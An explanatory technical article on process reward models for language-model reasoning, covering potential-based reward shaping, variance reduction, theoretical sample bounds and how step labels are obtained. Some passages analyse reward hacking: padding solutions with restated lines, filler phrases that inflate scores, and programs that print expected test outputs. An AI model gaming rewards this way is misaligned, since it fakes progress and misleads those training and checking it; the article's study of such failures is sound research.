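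If each step's reward is its score, the fifth step earns as much as the best of the others, though it adds nothing to the solution. Ten such lines would earn 10 points. Padding can even make a wrong solution earn more than a correct one. The wrong solution from the first section, which calculated the tax on the old price, had values of 0.80, 0.90, 0.10 and 0.00 after its four lines, which sum to 1.80. If the model restates the reduced price four times before making the mistake, and each restatement scores 0.90, the sum rises to 5.40. The correct four-line solution earns only 4.65, which is 3.65 for its steps plus 1 for the right answer. Rewarding the change in value at each step instead gives the wrong solution a total of −0.75, with or without the padding.

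*When LLM Reward Design Fails* (2026) describes the same problem outside text, where bonuses that repeat at every step can favour longer attempts or a delayed ending. A bonus given once for reaching a milestone cannot accumulate, but it can still change which attempts the policy is most likely to make.

Unlike the bicycle, a written solution never returns to an earlier state, because the state is all the text so far, which only grows. Exactly one route leads to each state, so the running total of rewards so far can serve as a potential. Any reward for steps of text is the change in that potential, and it can violate only the theorem's condition on the last state. Rewarding each step with its score violates that condition, because the running total ends at 3.65 or 4.65 instead of zero.

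Rewarding each step by the change in score, as in the table, also violates the condition, because the finished solution keeps its score of 1.00. If that score is set to zero, the fourth step's reward is 0 − 0.95 = −0.95, and the rewards for the four steps total −0.75. The step rewards for every other solution to the problem also total −0.75, whether the solution is right or wrong, short or padded. With the outcome reward added, a right solution gets 0.25 and a wrong one gets −0.75, so the difference between them is still 1, as it was before shaping.

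Whether to zero the last score matters most when the PRM is wrong. Suppose the PRM gives a finished solution 0.95 even though its answer is wrong. If that score is kept, the solution's score changes add up to +0.20, while those of an equally wrong solution with a final score of 0 add up to −0.75. The policy therefore earns more for wrong solutions that the PRM scores highly. *Characterizing, Evaluating, and Optimizing Complex Reasoning* (2026) starts from differences between a scorer's ratings of successive stretches of text. It gives the bare question a rating of zero and keeps the final rating, so the differences add up to the scorer's rating of the finished response. The Delta correction for padding, discussed again under reward hacking, also relies on cancellation between neighbouring steps.

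Exact shaping does not remove the incentive for reward hacking, because it preserves the goal set by the outcome reward, including that goal's flaws. If an answer matcher gives full marks for a lucky guess, or a test suite accepts a program that just prints the expected outputs, the shaped reward has the same best policies and the hack earns as much reward as before. A process reward can discourage the hack only by changing the goal, and the theorem then gives no protection against the PRM's own mistakes.

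Some developers give up the guarantee on purpose. *Tev* (2026), a paper on long tasks for AI agents, rewards changes in measured progress and lets an unfinished attempt keep the reward it has accumulated. Any attempt that passes the final check still outscores any that fails, but among failed attempts, one that nearly succeeds scores higher than one that fails early. Under exact shaping, all failed attempts at a task would have the same total reward. An algorithm such as GRPO, which compares totals within a group of attempts, would then have no difference to learn from if every attempt in the group failed.

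*SHAPE* (Ai, Shan and colleagues, 2026) departs from the theorem to shorten solutions. In its formula, $\gamma$ falls from 1 towards 0.9 as a text segment gets longer. A very long segment that leaves the score unchanged at 0.90 therefore earns 0.9 × 0.90 − 0.90 = −0.09 before weighting. On three small language models, average accuracy on five mathematics benchmarks was about 3 points higher than with GRPO, and solutions used 23% to 32% fewer tokens.

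### Speed, changing scores and filler

The theorem covers which policy is best but not how long training takes to find it. Wiewiora proved in *Potential-Based Shaping and Q-Value Initialization are Equivalent* that, for several standard algorithms, shaping with a fixed potential has the same effect as using that potential as the learner's initial estimate of each state's value. A good initial estimate shortens training, but the learner has to correct a bad one. The ideal potential would be the value of each state under the best policy, but *Bootstrapped Reward Shaping* (2025) points out that finding it would require already having the solution.

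In practice the gains vary. *Benchmarking Potential Based Rewards* found that a humanoid robot trained only marginally faster with potential-based rewards than with ordinary ones, although the potential-based terms were much less sensitive to their weighting. Computing the potential can also take more compute than it saves. In *Are Dense Rewards Worth Their Tokens in GRPO?*, Singh, Chen and colleagues (2026) estimated the chance of success at five points in each solution by sampling four continuations from each point, and used the changes in this estimate as rewards. On a language model with 1.5 billion parameters, this beat outcome-only GRPO by 1.5 percentage points after the same number of updates. But the continuations made up 91% of all generated tokens, and with equal numbers of tokens the method finished 14.3 points behind.

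A PRM may also change during training, as developers retrain it on the policy's latest solutions. The original proof assumed a fixed potential, but Devlin and Kudenko (2012) showed in *Dynamic Potential-Based Reward Shaping* that the terms still cancel when the potential changes, if the formula uses each state's score at the time the policy visited it. They demonstrated this with random potentials that never settled, although some researchers had believed that the potential had to settle before the policy could.

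Updating the PRM partway through a rollout can easily break this condition. Suppose a partial solution scores 0.90 when the model writes it, but 0.70 under the updated PRM. If the next step's reward is measured from 0.70 instead of 0.90, the total reward includes an extra 0.20 that should have cancelled. Scoring each whole rollout with the same version of the PRM avoids this.

Researchers still disagree about how much the 2012 result permits. *Automating Potential-based Reward Shaping with Vision Language Model Guidance* (2026) relies on it to keep improving a potential throughout training. *Length Value Model* (2026) cautions that the standard guarantee no longer applies directly when the potential and the policy change together. Bahrpeyma agrees for potentials that depend on the learner itself, arguing that any guarantee then applies to the learner and the environment as one combined system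 and does not carry over to the original task. This seems to include a PRM retrained on the policy's own solutions.

The last difficulty is that a PRM's score can change in response to words that don't advance the argument. Suppose the score rises from 0.80 to 0.95 when the model writes "Let me verify this carefully", then drops back to 0.80 after the next real line. The two changes, +0.15 and −0.15, cancel in the total, but whether they cancel in training depends on how the algorithm assigns credit. If each step receives only its own change, the filler gains 0.15 and becomes more likely, while the sound line after it is penalized by 0.15. Assigning credit this way is correct when the score equals the policy's true chance of success, because the change is then the advantage, and it is wrong wherever the score is wrong.

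Many methods for language models work this way or also rescale the rewards, so the theorem does not cover them. *TACO* (2026), a method for training models to use tools, adds a difference in potential under GRPO's normalisation. It therefore treats the theorem as an argument that the design is sound and does not claim an end-to-end guarantee. In theory, making the potential five times as large changes nothing, but the size of the reward matters for these methods. In a separate study with a fixed number of updates, Singh and colleagues centred and normalised their rewards before adding them. Accuracy stayed within 3 points of outcome-only GRPO with weights of up to 1, but fell 12.4 points behind with a weight of 5.

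If each step instead receives the sum of all rewards from there to the end, the filler gains nothing. With $\gamma = 1$, a final score of zero and an outcome reward $R$, that sum is

$$R - \Phi(s_t),$$

where $s_t$ is the text before the step. At the point where the model wrote the filler, it is $R - 0.80$ whatever sentence comes next, so the sentence helps only if it makes a right answer more likely. The potential has become a baseline that depends on the text so far, as the value network's prediction does in PPO.

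## Why do intermediate rewards reduce variance and speed up learning?

Training estimates the policy gradient from a limited sample of rollouts, so every update contains noise. Much of this noise comes from crediting or blaming a step for what happened elsewhere in the solution. These errors average out over enough rollouts, and intermediate rewards can reduce the number needed.

### A solution with ten independent steps

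Suppose a solution has 10 independent steps, and the policy gets each one right with probability 1/2. A parameter $\theta$ controls one of these steps, which is right with probability $p = 1/(1+e^{-\theta})$, and $\theta$ is currently 0. Let $x$ be 1 if the step is right and 0 if it is wrong. The term $\nabla \log \pi$ in the policy gradient is then $x - p$, which is +1/2 for a right step and −1/2 for a wrong one. Each solution gives the estimate

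$$g = \left(x - \tfrac12\right)\left(\text{credit} - \text{baseline}\right).$$

If the credit is the step's own correctness and the baseline is ½, a right step gives ½ × ½ = 0.25 and a wrong step gives (−½) × (−½) = 0.25. Both equal the true gradient, so the estimate has zero variance and one solution is enough to estimate it exactly.

Now suppose the grader gives only the number of right steps out of ten, and the baseline is the average total, 5. The other nine steps add noise to the estimate for this one. If this step is right but only three of the others are, the total is 4 and the estimate is ½ × (4 − 5) = −0.5, so the update makes a right step less likely. The mean estimate is still 0.25, because the other steps are equally likely to be right whether or not this one is. But each of them adds 1/16 to the variance, for a total of 9/16 and a standard deviation of 0.75. Reducing the standard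 error to 0.05, or 20% of the gradient, takes (0.75/0.05)² = 225 solutions.

Outcome rewards for reasoning are usually harsher than a count, because one error spoils the answer. If the reward is 1 when all ten steps are right and 0 otherwise, only one solution in 1,024 earns anything. Without a baseline, a success contributes ½ to the estimate and a failure contributes nothing, so the gradient is 1/2048. The relative error is about one over the square root of the number of successes. An error of 20% therefore takes 25 successes, or about 25,600 solutions. (Subtracting the average reward changes this by less than 1%.)

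The table gives the number of solutions needed for the same 20% accuracy as solutions get longer.

| Steps | Step's own correctness | Number of right steps | Reward only if all are right |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1 | 225 | 25,600 |
| 20 | 1 | 475 | 26 million |
| 30 | 1 | 725 | 27 billion |

The all-or-nothing reward and the count of right steps are different objectives, so the comparison uses relative error. Getting every step right maximizes both, but they can rank imperfect policies differently. On a ten-step problem, a policy that always gets nine steps right and fails the tenth averages 9 right steps but never solves the problem. A policy that gets each step right 80% of the time averages only 8 but solves the problem 11% of the time. *The Critical Horizon* (Emadi, 2026) gives a longer example, in which a policy with 99% accuracy on each of 100 steps averages 99 right steps, but only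 37% of its solutions contain no error.

With an all-or-nothing reward, the number of sampled solutions needed falls quickly as the policy improves. If each step is right 90% of the time, 35% of solutions succeed, and about 47 solutions give the same relative accuracy without a baseline. Step rewards can therefore help most on problems that the policy rarely solves.

The example also assumes independent steps, but real steps depend on one another. In the shirt problem, charging tax on the old price also made the final total wrong. Suppose the first step of a two-step solution is right half the time, and the second is right with probability 0.9 after a right first step and 0.1 after a wrong one. Getting the first step right adds 1 + 0.8 = 1.8 right steps on average, so the true gradient is 0.25 × 1.8 = 0.45. Crediting the first step only with its own correctness still gives 0.25 every time,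 so the estimate has no noise but misses almost half of the step's effect.

### Tools for reducing the noise

A better estimate of a step's contribution has to include the step's consequences and exclude unrelated luck. Reinforcement learning has several general methods for this, and most of them work better with intermediate rewards.

The simplest way to reduce variance with intermediate rewards is to credit each step with its reward-to-go, the sum of the rewards from that step onwards. This leaves out earlier rewards, which only add noise because the step cannot affect them. If the ten independent steps each earn a reward as they occur, the estimate for the first step contains noise from the nine later ones, while the estimate for the last step contains none. Averaged over the ten steps, the variance falls by half, from 9/16 to 9/32. With a single reward at the end, the reward-to-go makes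 no difference, because every step is credited with the whole reward.

A baseline subtracts the reward the policy would have received anyway. In the version where the grader counts right steps, leaving out the baseline of 5 raises the number of solutions needed from 225 to 2,725. The average reward is the usual baseline, but it is not always the best one. Suppose a step is right 90% of the time and its credit is its own correctness. A baseline of 0.9 then gives an estimate of 0.01 when the step is right and 0.81 when it is wrong, and this noise raises the number of solutions needed to about 178. With a baseline of 0.1, the estimate is 0.09 whether the step is right or wrong.

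Neither tool removes the noise from later steps. For that, training can replace the later rewards with a prediction of them, using a learned value function $V$. With no discount, the credit for the action at step $t$ is

$$\delta_t = r_t + V(s_{t+1}) - V(s_t),$$

the reward for the step plus the change in expected future reward. In the dependent two-step solution, the value at the start is 1. A right first step earns 1 and leaves an expected 0.9 to come, so $\delta$ is 1 + 0.9 − 1 = +0.9. A wrong one earns 0 and leaves 0.1, so $\delta$ is −0.9. Multiplying by +½ or −½ gives 0.45 in both cases, the true gradient with no noise. As in poker, a good estimate of what was going to happen removes the luck without changing the average.

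Exact values would also help with the all-or-nothing reward. The chance of success is 1/1024 at the start. It rises to 1/512 if the first step is right and falls to 0 if it is wrong, a change of 1/1024 either way. The gradient estimate for the first step is then 1/2048 every time, so one solution is enough where 25,600 would be needed without the values. The tenth step benefits far less. It affects the result only when the first nine steps are right, which happens once in 512 solutions, so estimating its gradient still takes about 12,800 solutions. Accurate values remove noise, but they cannot make the policy reach the later steps without a mistake. That happens more often only as the policy gradually gets better at the earlier steps.

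In practice the value function is a trained network that makes mistakes, so training has to decide how far to rely on it. Generalized advantage estimation (GAE), which PPO commonly uses, makes this a matter of degree:

$$\hat A_t = \delta_t + (\gamma\lambda)\,\delta_{t+1} + (\gamma\lambda)^2\,\delta_{t+2} + \dots$$

$\gamma$ is the discount factor and $\lambda$ is a number from 0 to 1. At $\lambda = 0$ the credit is $\delta_t$ alone, so training relies entirely on the predicted value after the step to account for later rewards. At $\lambda = 1$ and $\gamma = 1$ the intermediate values cancel and the credit is the actual return minus $V(s_t)$, so the value function serves only as a baseline. The next table applies GAE to the first of the ten independent steps, assuming a reward for each correct step and exact values.

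| $\lambda$ | Variance | Solutions needed for 20% accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.56 | 225 |
| 0.9 | 0.23 | 91 |
| 0.5 | 0.02 | 8 |
| 0 | 0 | 1 |

### Bias in exchange for variance

The last row is the best only because the values are exact. At $\lambda = 1$, an error in the value function changes only the baseline, which affects the noise but not the average update. At smaller $\lambda$, the error also changes the credit each step receives, which can change the average update. Using a PRM's scores in place of actual results carries the same risk.

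If a flawed scorer always estimates the gradient as 0.20 when the true value is 0.25, its error is 20%. That is the same as the typical error when the grader counts correct steps in 225 solutions. With fewer solutions, the flawed scorer is usually more accurate. With 900, the error from counting falls to 10%, while the scorer's stays at 20% no matter how much data is added. A slightly biased score is therefore most useful when rollouts are scarce.

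A larger bias can reverse the update. Suppose a scorer gives 0.5 to a right step written plainly and 0.7 to a wrong step written confidently, with a baseline of 0.6. The right step contributes ½ × (0.5 − 0.6) = −0.05, and the wrong step contributes −½ × (0.7 − 0.6) = −0.05. Every solution gives the same estimate, and it points in the wrong direction. Much of the noise in the updates cancels over thousands of steps, but a bias like this pushes the policy the same way every time. The training curve might look unusually smooth while the policy gets worse, so low variance alone is weak evidence that a process reward is good.

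### When all rollouts fail or all succeed

Intermediate rewards have an additional benefit for group-based methods such as GRPO and RLOO, which learn only from reward differences within a group. If only the final outcome is rewarded and the rollouts in a group all fail or all succeed, every reward equals the average and every advantage is zero. The computation spent on that group then contributes nothing to the reward-driven part of the update.

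Groups in which all rollouts fail or all succeed are common at the two ends of the difficulty range. At a success rate of 1 in 1,024, 99.2% of groups of eight contain no success, as do 94% of groups of 64. At a success rate of 95%, all eight rollouts succeed in 66% of groups. Developers can avoid this by choosing problems of medium difficulty, but then the model does not train on the problems it cannot yet solve.

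*LongRLVR* (2026) analyzes a similar problem in questions about long documents, where a model has to pick out the relevant passages before it answers. The gradient for selecting a passage is a covariance between the reward and the selection. If the answer is almost always wrong whichever single passage the model adds, the covariance is close to zero. *LongRLVR* proves that these gradients vanish when only the answer earns a reward, both for the basic policy gradient and for GRPO. Adding a separate reward for each relevant passage fixes this.

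Step scores can also create differences within a group of failed solutions, because a solution with nine correct steps scores higher than one with two, unless exact potential-based shaping makes their totals equal. They also create differences when every solution succeeds, but those differences depend entirely on what the scorer rewards, which could be sound reasoning over a lucky guess or just a particular style.

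### How much more data do outcome rewards need?

In the ten-step example, the number of samples needed grew in proportion to the solution's length when a count of correct steps replaced step rewards, and it doubled with each extra step when the reward was all-or-nothing. The theoretical results fall into two similar groups.

Jia, Rakhlin and Xie (2025), in *Do We Need to Verify Step by Step?*, studied learning from a fixed set of rollouts, known as offline learning. Each rollout has $H$ steps ($H$ is called the horizon), and its total reward, between 0 and 1, is the sum of hidden step rewards. The learner sees only the total. It searches a set $\mathcal R$ of candidate reward functions, which must include the true one, for the step rewards whose sums best fit the observed totals. It can then give these inferred rewards to any algorithm that needs step rewards. Jia and colleagues prove that,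 with probability at least $1-\delta$, for every policy $\pi$,

$$\big|\hat J(\pi) - J(\pi)\big| \;\lesssim\; H^{3/2}\sqrt{\frac{C(\pi)\,\log(|\mathcal R|/\delta)}{n}} .$$

The left side is the difference between the return that the inferred rewards predict for the policy and its actual return. $n$ is the number of rollouts, and the symbol $\lesssim$ omits a constant factor. Because $n$ is under a square root, the number of rollouts that guarantees a given accuracy grows with $H^3$, which is polynomial rather than exponential. Doubling the number of steps therefore multiplies the number of rollouts by eight.

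The coverage condition is expressed by $C(\pi)$, which is the largest ratio, over all states and actions, of how often the new policy takes an action in a state to how often the data contain that action in that state. If a choice appears in 3% of the data and the new policy makes it 30% of the time, $C(\pi)$ is at least 10. If the new policy takes an action that never appears in the data, $C(\pi)$ is infinite and the theorem gives no guarantee about that policy.

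Totals are enough even if the learner gets individual step rewards wrong. If it overestimates one step reward by 0.3 and underestimates another by 0.3, the total is still right. The proof relies on states that several routes share. Suppose two openings, A and B, lead to the same state, from which two endings, C and D, are possible. If the data include all four combinations and the learner predicts all four totals correctly, its errors on A and B must be equal, and its errors on C and D must be the same size with the opposite sign. The errors then cancel in every combination, including those that the new policy prefers.

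Written solutions lack such shared states, since only one route leads to each partial text. If a state in the ten-step example recorded only which step came next, a perfect policy would always make the correct choice and the data would contain that choice half the time, giving $C = 2$. When the state includes all the earlier steps, a perfect policy always takes the fully correct path, but the data contain that path only once in 1,024 rollouts, so $C = 1{,}024$. Jia and colleagues acknowledge that coverage of steps reduces to coverage of whole rollouts for language models choosing tokens.

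Standard guarantees for learning from step rewards also contain $C$, so the comparison between the two kinds of feedback still holds. But when $C$ is extremely large, we can learn little about real training from either guarantee. Jia and colleagues conclude that any gap in practice probably comes from the algorithms rather than from a fundamental lack of information in outcomes. For text, I think the theorem only removes one general argument for step labels.

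Ren and Xie (2026), in *When Does Trajectory-Level Supervision Permit Efficient Offline Reinforcement Learning?*, estimated more precisely how many extra rollouts a learner needs when it sees only total rewards. They let each step reward range from 0 to 1, so a total can be as large as $H$, and the exponents are not directly comparable with the earlier ones. To come within $\varepsilon$ of the best policy from totals alone, a learner needs about $H^4/\varepsilon^2$ rollouts when coverage is good, and no algorithm can do much better. For step rewards, they cite a lower bound of $H^3/\varepsilon^2$. This suggests that learning from totals takes about $H$ times as many rollouts, or ten times as many for a ten-step problem.

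Ren and Xie prove, however, that when success requires every step to be right, any offline learner may need on the order of $2^H$ rollouts, even with $C$ no larger than 2. The problem is like opening a combination lock. With two options at each of $H$ steps and one correct combination, a random attempt succeeds with probability $2^{-H}$, and each failure rules out only one combination. If labels showed which steps were right, a single attempt would reveal the whole combination, because the other option must be correct at each step marked wrong. Mathematical reasoning is somewhere between a lock and a sum, because a model can sometimes notice and repair an error.

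### Learning while exploring

Reinforcement learning on language models is usually online, meaning that the policy generates its own training data. *Outcome-Based Online Reinforcement Learning* (Chen, Jia and colleagues, 2025) gives an algorithm for this setting that learns from total rewards. The number of rollouts it needs is proportional to $H^3/\varepsilon^2$ times a measure of how hard it is for one dataset to cover every policy. This is within a factor of about $H$ of the number needed by a comparable algorithm that receives step rewards.

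They also prove that the gap can be exponential, and the construction is simple enough to check. The environment hides a direction $v$ in a space of $d$ dimensions. The learner chooses a direction $a$ from a large list that includes $v$, and receives two rewards. Write $m$ for the similarity between $a$ and $v$, which is 1 for a perfect match and at most 2/3 for every other direction on the list. The average rewards are

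$$r_1 = \tfrac13\big[1 + m + \max(0,\, m - \tfrac23)\big], \qquad r_2 = \tfrac13\,[1 - m].$$

In the sum, $+m$ and $-m$ cancel. The total averages 2/3 for every wrong direction and 7/9 for the right one, so the learner can't tell how close a wrong guess was. The list can be exponentially long in $d$, and in 100 dimensions it can hold more than 600 million directions. A learner that sees $r_2$ separately can measure the similarity and work out $v$ in a number of attempts that grows only with $d^2$.

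The exponential separation is correct, and it does not contradict the polynomial upper bound, because a list this long also makes the coverage measure exponentially large. But the example depends on a second reward that leaks the answer and is lower for better choices, unlike labels for correct reasoning steps. The result rules out a general equivalence but gives little evidence of how often a large gap occurs in practice.

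Another example from Chen and colleagues is closer to how developers use reward models. The learner's first move always earns 0.20, and its second earns 0.20 or 0.19, depending on which move it chooses. A wrong reward model assigns 0 to the first move, 0.38 to the better second move and 0.39 to the worse one. The true and wrong models therefore both predict a total of 0.39 for the worse second move. If the learner adopts the wrong model, it keeps choosing that move and receiving the predicted total. It never tries the alternative, which would earn 0.40, so it never collects the data that would correct the model. The loss here is only 0.01. The algorithm of Chen and colleagues avoids this problem by fitting rewards and values together and favoring optimistic estimates, which makes it explore.

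Emadi argues that a step's distance from the end itself makes the step harder to evaluate from outcomes. If each later step preserves only a fraction $\eta$ of the statistical difference between a good and a bad early step, the number of outcomes needed to detect that difference grows as $(1/\eta)^{\text{distance}}$. With $\eta = 0.9$, a step 50 steps before the end needs about 194 times as many outcomes as one at the end. However, the same loss shrinks the early step's effect on the success rate, so the theorem mostly applies to steps that matter little. The effect of an early mistake that ruins an otherwise reliable solution does not shrink in this way.

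*Post-Training with Policy Gradients* (Mousavi-Hosseini and Erdogdu, 2026) makes the clearest theoretical case for process rewards. It considers answers of $N$ tokens with $k$ options for each token. In the worst case, the number of reward queries the learner needs grows like $k^N$ with outcome rewards, but only like $Nk$ with a process reward that checks after each token whether the answer is still correct. With the process reward, the learner tries options for one token until one passes, then moves on to the next. For 10 tokens with two options each, $k^N$ is 1,024 and $Nk$ is 20.

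This is consistent with the polynomial bound of Jia and colleagues, which limits the number of rollouts needed to learn what earns a reward. Mousavi-Hosseini and Erdogdu instead count the attempts needed to find an answer that earns one, and that number can be exponential even if the learner has a perfect model of the outcome reward.

Their assumptions favor process rewards. Each prompt has exactly one correct response, whereas a real solution can be worded in many ways, and the checker makes no errors. They also train only a linear layer on top of fixed features. Outcome rewards require an exponential amount of training only on prompts that the original model almost never solves. If it already gives the right answer with probability $\alpha$, outcome rewards are enough, and the amount of training needed grows roughly as $1/\alpha$. Outcome rewards are therefore practical for a problem that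 the model solves once in 50 attempts, but not for one that it solves once in a billion.

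## Where do the scores for reasoning steps come from?

Developers get step scores from human annotators, from sampled continuations of unfinished solutions, or from other language models, because no error-free checker exists for ordinary written reasoning. The theoretical case for process rewards is strongest when such a checker is available. The three sources measure different quantities, and a PRM trained on their scores learns their mistakes.

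### Human labels

Lightman and colleagues collected the best-known set of human labels, PRM800K. It has about 800,000 step labels on 75,000 solutions to 12,000 mathematics problems, all written by a version of GPT-4. Annotators gave each step one of three labels:

- *Neutral* if the step is correct, reasonable in context, and contains only computations that are easy to verify.
- *Positive* if it meets those conditions and also moves towards the solution.
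- *Negative* in every other case.

The labels mix correctness with usefulness and clarity. A correct step can be labeled negative if it skips a computation that the annotator cannot easily check. Some of this detail was later lost because the method that worked best for scoring whole solutions counted neutral steps as positive.

Annotators saw the right final answer but no reference solution, as seeing one might have biased them towards one method. In the main phase, they stopped labelling each solution at the first negative step, partly so that the location of the first mistake would be the only information step labels added to outcome labels.

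Human labels for reasoning steps are expensive. Lightman and colleagues only accepted annotators who agreed with them on at least 75% of 30 test questions, and they later removed those whose quality slipped. To get more from each label, they mostly had annotators label wrong solutions that their current PRM rated highly. In a smaller experiment, choosing solutions this way made labeling about 2.6 times as data-efficient.

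They then tested whether the resulting PRM chose better solutions than an ORM trained on a dataset about ten times larger. On 234 questions from recent science and mathematics exams, with 100 candidate solutions each, the PRM chose a correct solution 72.9% of the time, compared with 63.8% for the ORM and 61.3% for a majority vote. Because the two training sets differed, they also trained a series of small reward models on identical solutions, which the large PRM labelled in place of the annotators. Models trained on step labels did better than those trained on whole-solution labels at every dataset size. These experiments only tested selection among finished solutions, without reinforcement learning.

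Even experts often disagree about where a solution goes wrong. For *ProcessBench*, Zheng, Zhang and colleagues (2024) recruited annotators with doctoral-level knowledge of mathematics to find the first error in 3,400 solutions, and gave them reference solutions. Three annotators checked each solution, or up to five if the first three disagreed. The researchers dropped about 30% of the solutions because they never got three matching verdicts or failed another check. Among the remaining flawed solutions, the first three annotators agreed on 67% for grade-school problems but only 48% for the hardest olympiad problems.

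### Sampled continuations

In *Math-Shepherd*, Wang, Li and colleagues (2023) labelled steps automatically instead of using human annotators. They cut a solution off after a step, had a language model (the completer) finish it several times, and compared the final answers with the known correct answer. The step's score is either the fraction of continuations that reach the correct answer (a soft label), or 1 if any continuation reaches it and 0 if none does (a hard label). With 8 continuations per step, they labelled about 440,000 solutions.

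Suppose the problem is to find the last digit of $7^{2026}$, which is 9. The table shows two partial solutions from each of two attempts, with invented counts for a fairly weak completer.

| Last step written | Is it right? | Successes out of 8 | Soft label | Hard label |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A1. The last digits of powers of 7 repeat: 7, 9, 3, 1 | yes | 6 | 0.75 | 1 |
| A2. Dividing 2026 by 4 leaves 3 | no, it leaves 2 | 2 | 0.25 | 1 |
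| B1. $7^{2026} = 49^{1013}$ | yes | 0 | 0.00 | 0 |
| B2. 49 is one less than a multiple of 10, so every odd power of 49 is too | yes | 7 | 0.88 | 1 |

Six of the eight continuations from A2 use its wrong remainder and answer 3. The other two redo the division and get the correct answer, 9, so A2 gets a hard label of 1 even though it is wrong. B1 is correct but gets a 0, because the completer never uses it successfully. The next line states the key idea, and from there the completer nearly always succeeds.

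Both mistakes happen because continuations estimate the completer's chance of success from that point, which is a value in the sense of the earlier sections. They don't measure whether the step is correct, however many are sampled. Suppose the completer succeeds 10% of the time after a wrong step that it sometimes repairs, and also 10% of the time after a right step in a very hard problem. With 8 continuations, either step gets a hard label of 1 with probability $1 - 0.9^8$, or 57%. With 64, the probability is 99.9%. Sampling more continuations therefore makes the label more likely to be correct for the right step but less likely for the wrong one.

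Wang and colleagues saw something similar when they checked 160 steps from grade-school math solutions by hand. With a 70-billion-parameter completer, hard labels were 86% accurate at four continuations per step but became less accurate with more, which they attributed to false positives. Soft labels kept getting closer to the human labels as the number of continuations grew. Larger completers gave better labels, and one that had not trained on the questions gave much worse ones.

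The main cost is computation. Labelling all 16 steps of a solution with 8 continuations each takes 128 continuations. Luo, Liu and colleagues (2024), in *Improve Mathematical Reasoning in Language Models by Automated Process Supervision*, reduced this with a method called OmegaPRM, which looks for the first error by binary search:

1. Take a solution with a wrong answer and sample continuations from its midpoint.
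2. If any of them succeeds, assume that the first half is sound and search the second half. If none does, search the first half.
3. Repeat until the remaining piece is short enough to count as one step.

Four rounds are enough for 16 steps, so the search needs 32 continuations instead of 128. OmegaPRM also stores the continuations in a tree and starts new searches from them, favoring those that reached a wrong answer after a promising beginning. With the same computing budget, it produced 15 million labels, compared with 200,000 from labelling every step. *An Efficient and Precise Training Data Construction Framework for Process-supervised Reward Model* (2025) speeds up the search further by choosing the starting point based on the question's difficulty.

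The search is fast because it assumes that success is possible at every point before the first error and impossible afterwards. One false reading can therefore send it into the wrong half of the solution. If the reading after a step like B1 is 0, the search skips all the later steps. To reduce such errors, Luo and colleagues removed questions that were too easy or too hard for the model. The method also needs a known answer for each question, so it cannot label open-ended work.

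### Choosing answers and finding errors

Both teams evaluated their PRMs mainly by selection, and sampled labels did well. With OmegaPRM's labels, a PRM-weighted vote among 64 solutions from a Gemini model got 69.4% on 500 MATH problems, compared with 67.6% for PRM800K and 67.2% for an unweighted vote. ProcessBench tests a different skill. The PRM has to locate the first error in a solution or report that there is none. If $a$ is its accuracy on flawed solutions and $b$ its accuracy on correct ones, its score is

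$$F_1 = \frac{2ab}{a+b}.$$

A PRM that accepts every solution has $a = 0$ and scores 0, however many correct solutions it accepts.

Zhang, Zheng and colleagues (2025), who work on Alibaba's Qwen models, used both tests to compare label sources in *The Lessons of Developing Process Reward Models in Mathematical Reasoning*. They trained each PRM from the same 7-billion-parameter model. In the table, "selection" is the average accuracy on seven sets of problems when the PRM chooses one of eight solutions. A majority vote over the same eight solutions got 66.2%.

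| Source of labels | Solutions | Selection (%) | ProcessBench $F_1$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sampled (Math-Shepherd data) | 440,000 | 64.3 | 28.9 |
| Sampled (Qwen data) | 860,000 | 65.9 | 40.1 |
| Language model as judge (Qwen data) | 860,000 | 65.3 | 46.5 |
| Human (PRM800K) | 264,000 | 64.9 | 56.5 |

The sources differ by at most 1.6 points on selection but by up to 28 points on finding errors. Only the two middle rows use the same solutions, so the gap between human labels and the other sources may partly reflect different solutions. Still, human labels did best with the least data. They all came from MATH problems, yet their advantage over sampled labels was largest on olympiad problems.

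Selection hides these differences because it checks only the final answer. In ProcessBench, which uses solutions written by open models from 2024 and earlier, annotators found errors in 3.5% of the grade-school solutions with right answers, 18.8% of those for MATH, and 51.8% of those for Omni-MATH, the hardest set. A PRM that rejects a right answer because of flawed reasoning can score lower in selection. The PRM trained on Math-Shepherd data caught 3.8% of such cases on average, compared with 38.2% for the one trained on PRM800K. Flawed reasoning also makes the sampled labels less reliable, since a continuation counts as a success whenever it reaches the right answer, even through errors.

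Zhang and colleagues got better results by combining sources. They kept a solution only if the sampled labels and a language model judge agreed on where the first error was. About 40% of the data remained, and a PRM trained on it found errors about as well as one trained on all the judge's labels. Their final PRMs, which used this filter, scored 73.5 with 7 billion parameters and 78.3 with 72 billion.

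They also found that hard labels clearly beat soft ones after filtering, though the difference was small before filtering. Luo and colleagues had found the reverse on their own test, where soft labels gave 70.1% accuracy on individual steps and hard labels gave 63.3%. The better choice may depend on how noisy the labels are.

PRMs trained on sampled labels remain weak at this task. In September 2026, *Learning Process Rewards via Reasoning State Propagation* reported a very low ProcessBench score for a PRM trained on automatically generated step labels. The larger-scale Qwen PRM was still the strongest overall in the paper's comparison.

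### Judges and written critiques

A developer can also prompt a general language model to judge a solution step by step. In one ProcessBench case, a solution included the false equation $\cos\theta = \cos(180^\circ - \theta)$. The judge, a reasoning model called QwQ-32B-Preview, tested it with $\theta = 30^\circ$, found that the two sides had opposite signs, and reported the error. This method requires no known answer or continuations, but the judge can misjudge a step if its own mathematics is wrong.

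Stronger models are much better at judging reasoning steps. Within the Qwen2.5 family, average ProcessBench scores rose from 32.6 at 7 billion parameters to 61.2 at 72 billion. QwQ scored 71.5, and OpenAI's o1-mini scored 87.9, well above the best Qwen PRM. These reasoning models write at length before judging, whereas an ordinary PRM scores each step in a single pass.

The weaker judges tend to be lenient, and a PRM trained on their labels can become lenient too. Zhang and colleagues trained a PRM on a judge's labels, and it accepted 95% to 99% of correct solutions but located only 22% to 44% of the errors, depending on the problem set.

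ProcessBench is now an old test, and *GPRM* (2026) still uses o1-mini's score of 87.9 as a point of comparison. Newer benchmarks leave more room for improvement. On Hard2Verify, *Reasoning Jury* (2026) reports balanced $F_1$ scores for individual steps of 83.9 for GPT-5.4, 73.7 for Claude Opus 4.6 and 69.4 for the best open model. Each score is based on only about 200 solutions. For agents that use tools, *AgentProcessBench* (2026) reports that the best proprietary judge labelled 81.6% of steps correctly and the best open one 68.5%. Letting one small model reason before it answered raised its accuracy by 6.1 points.

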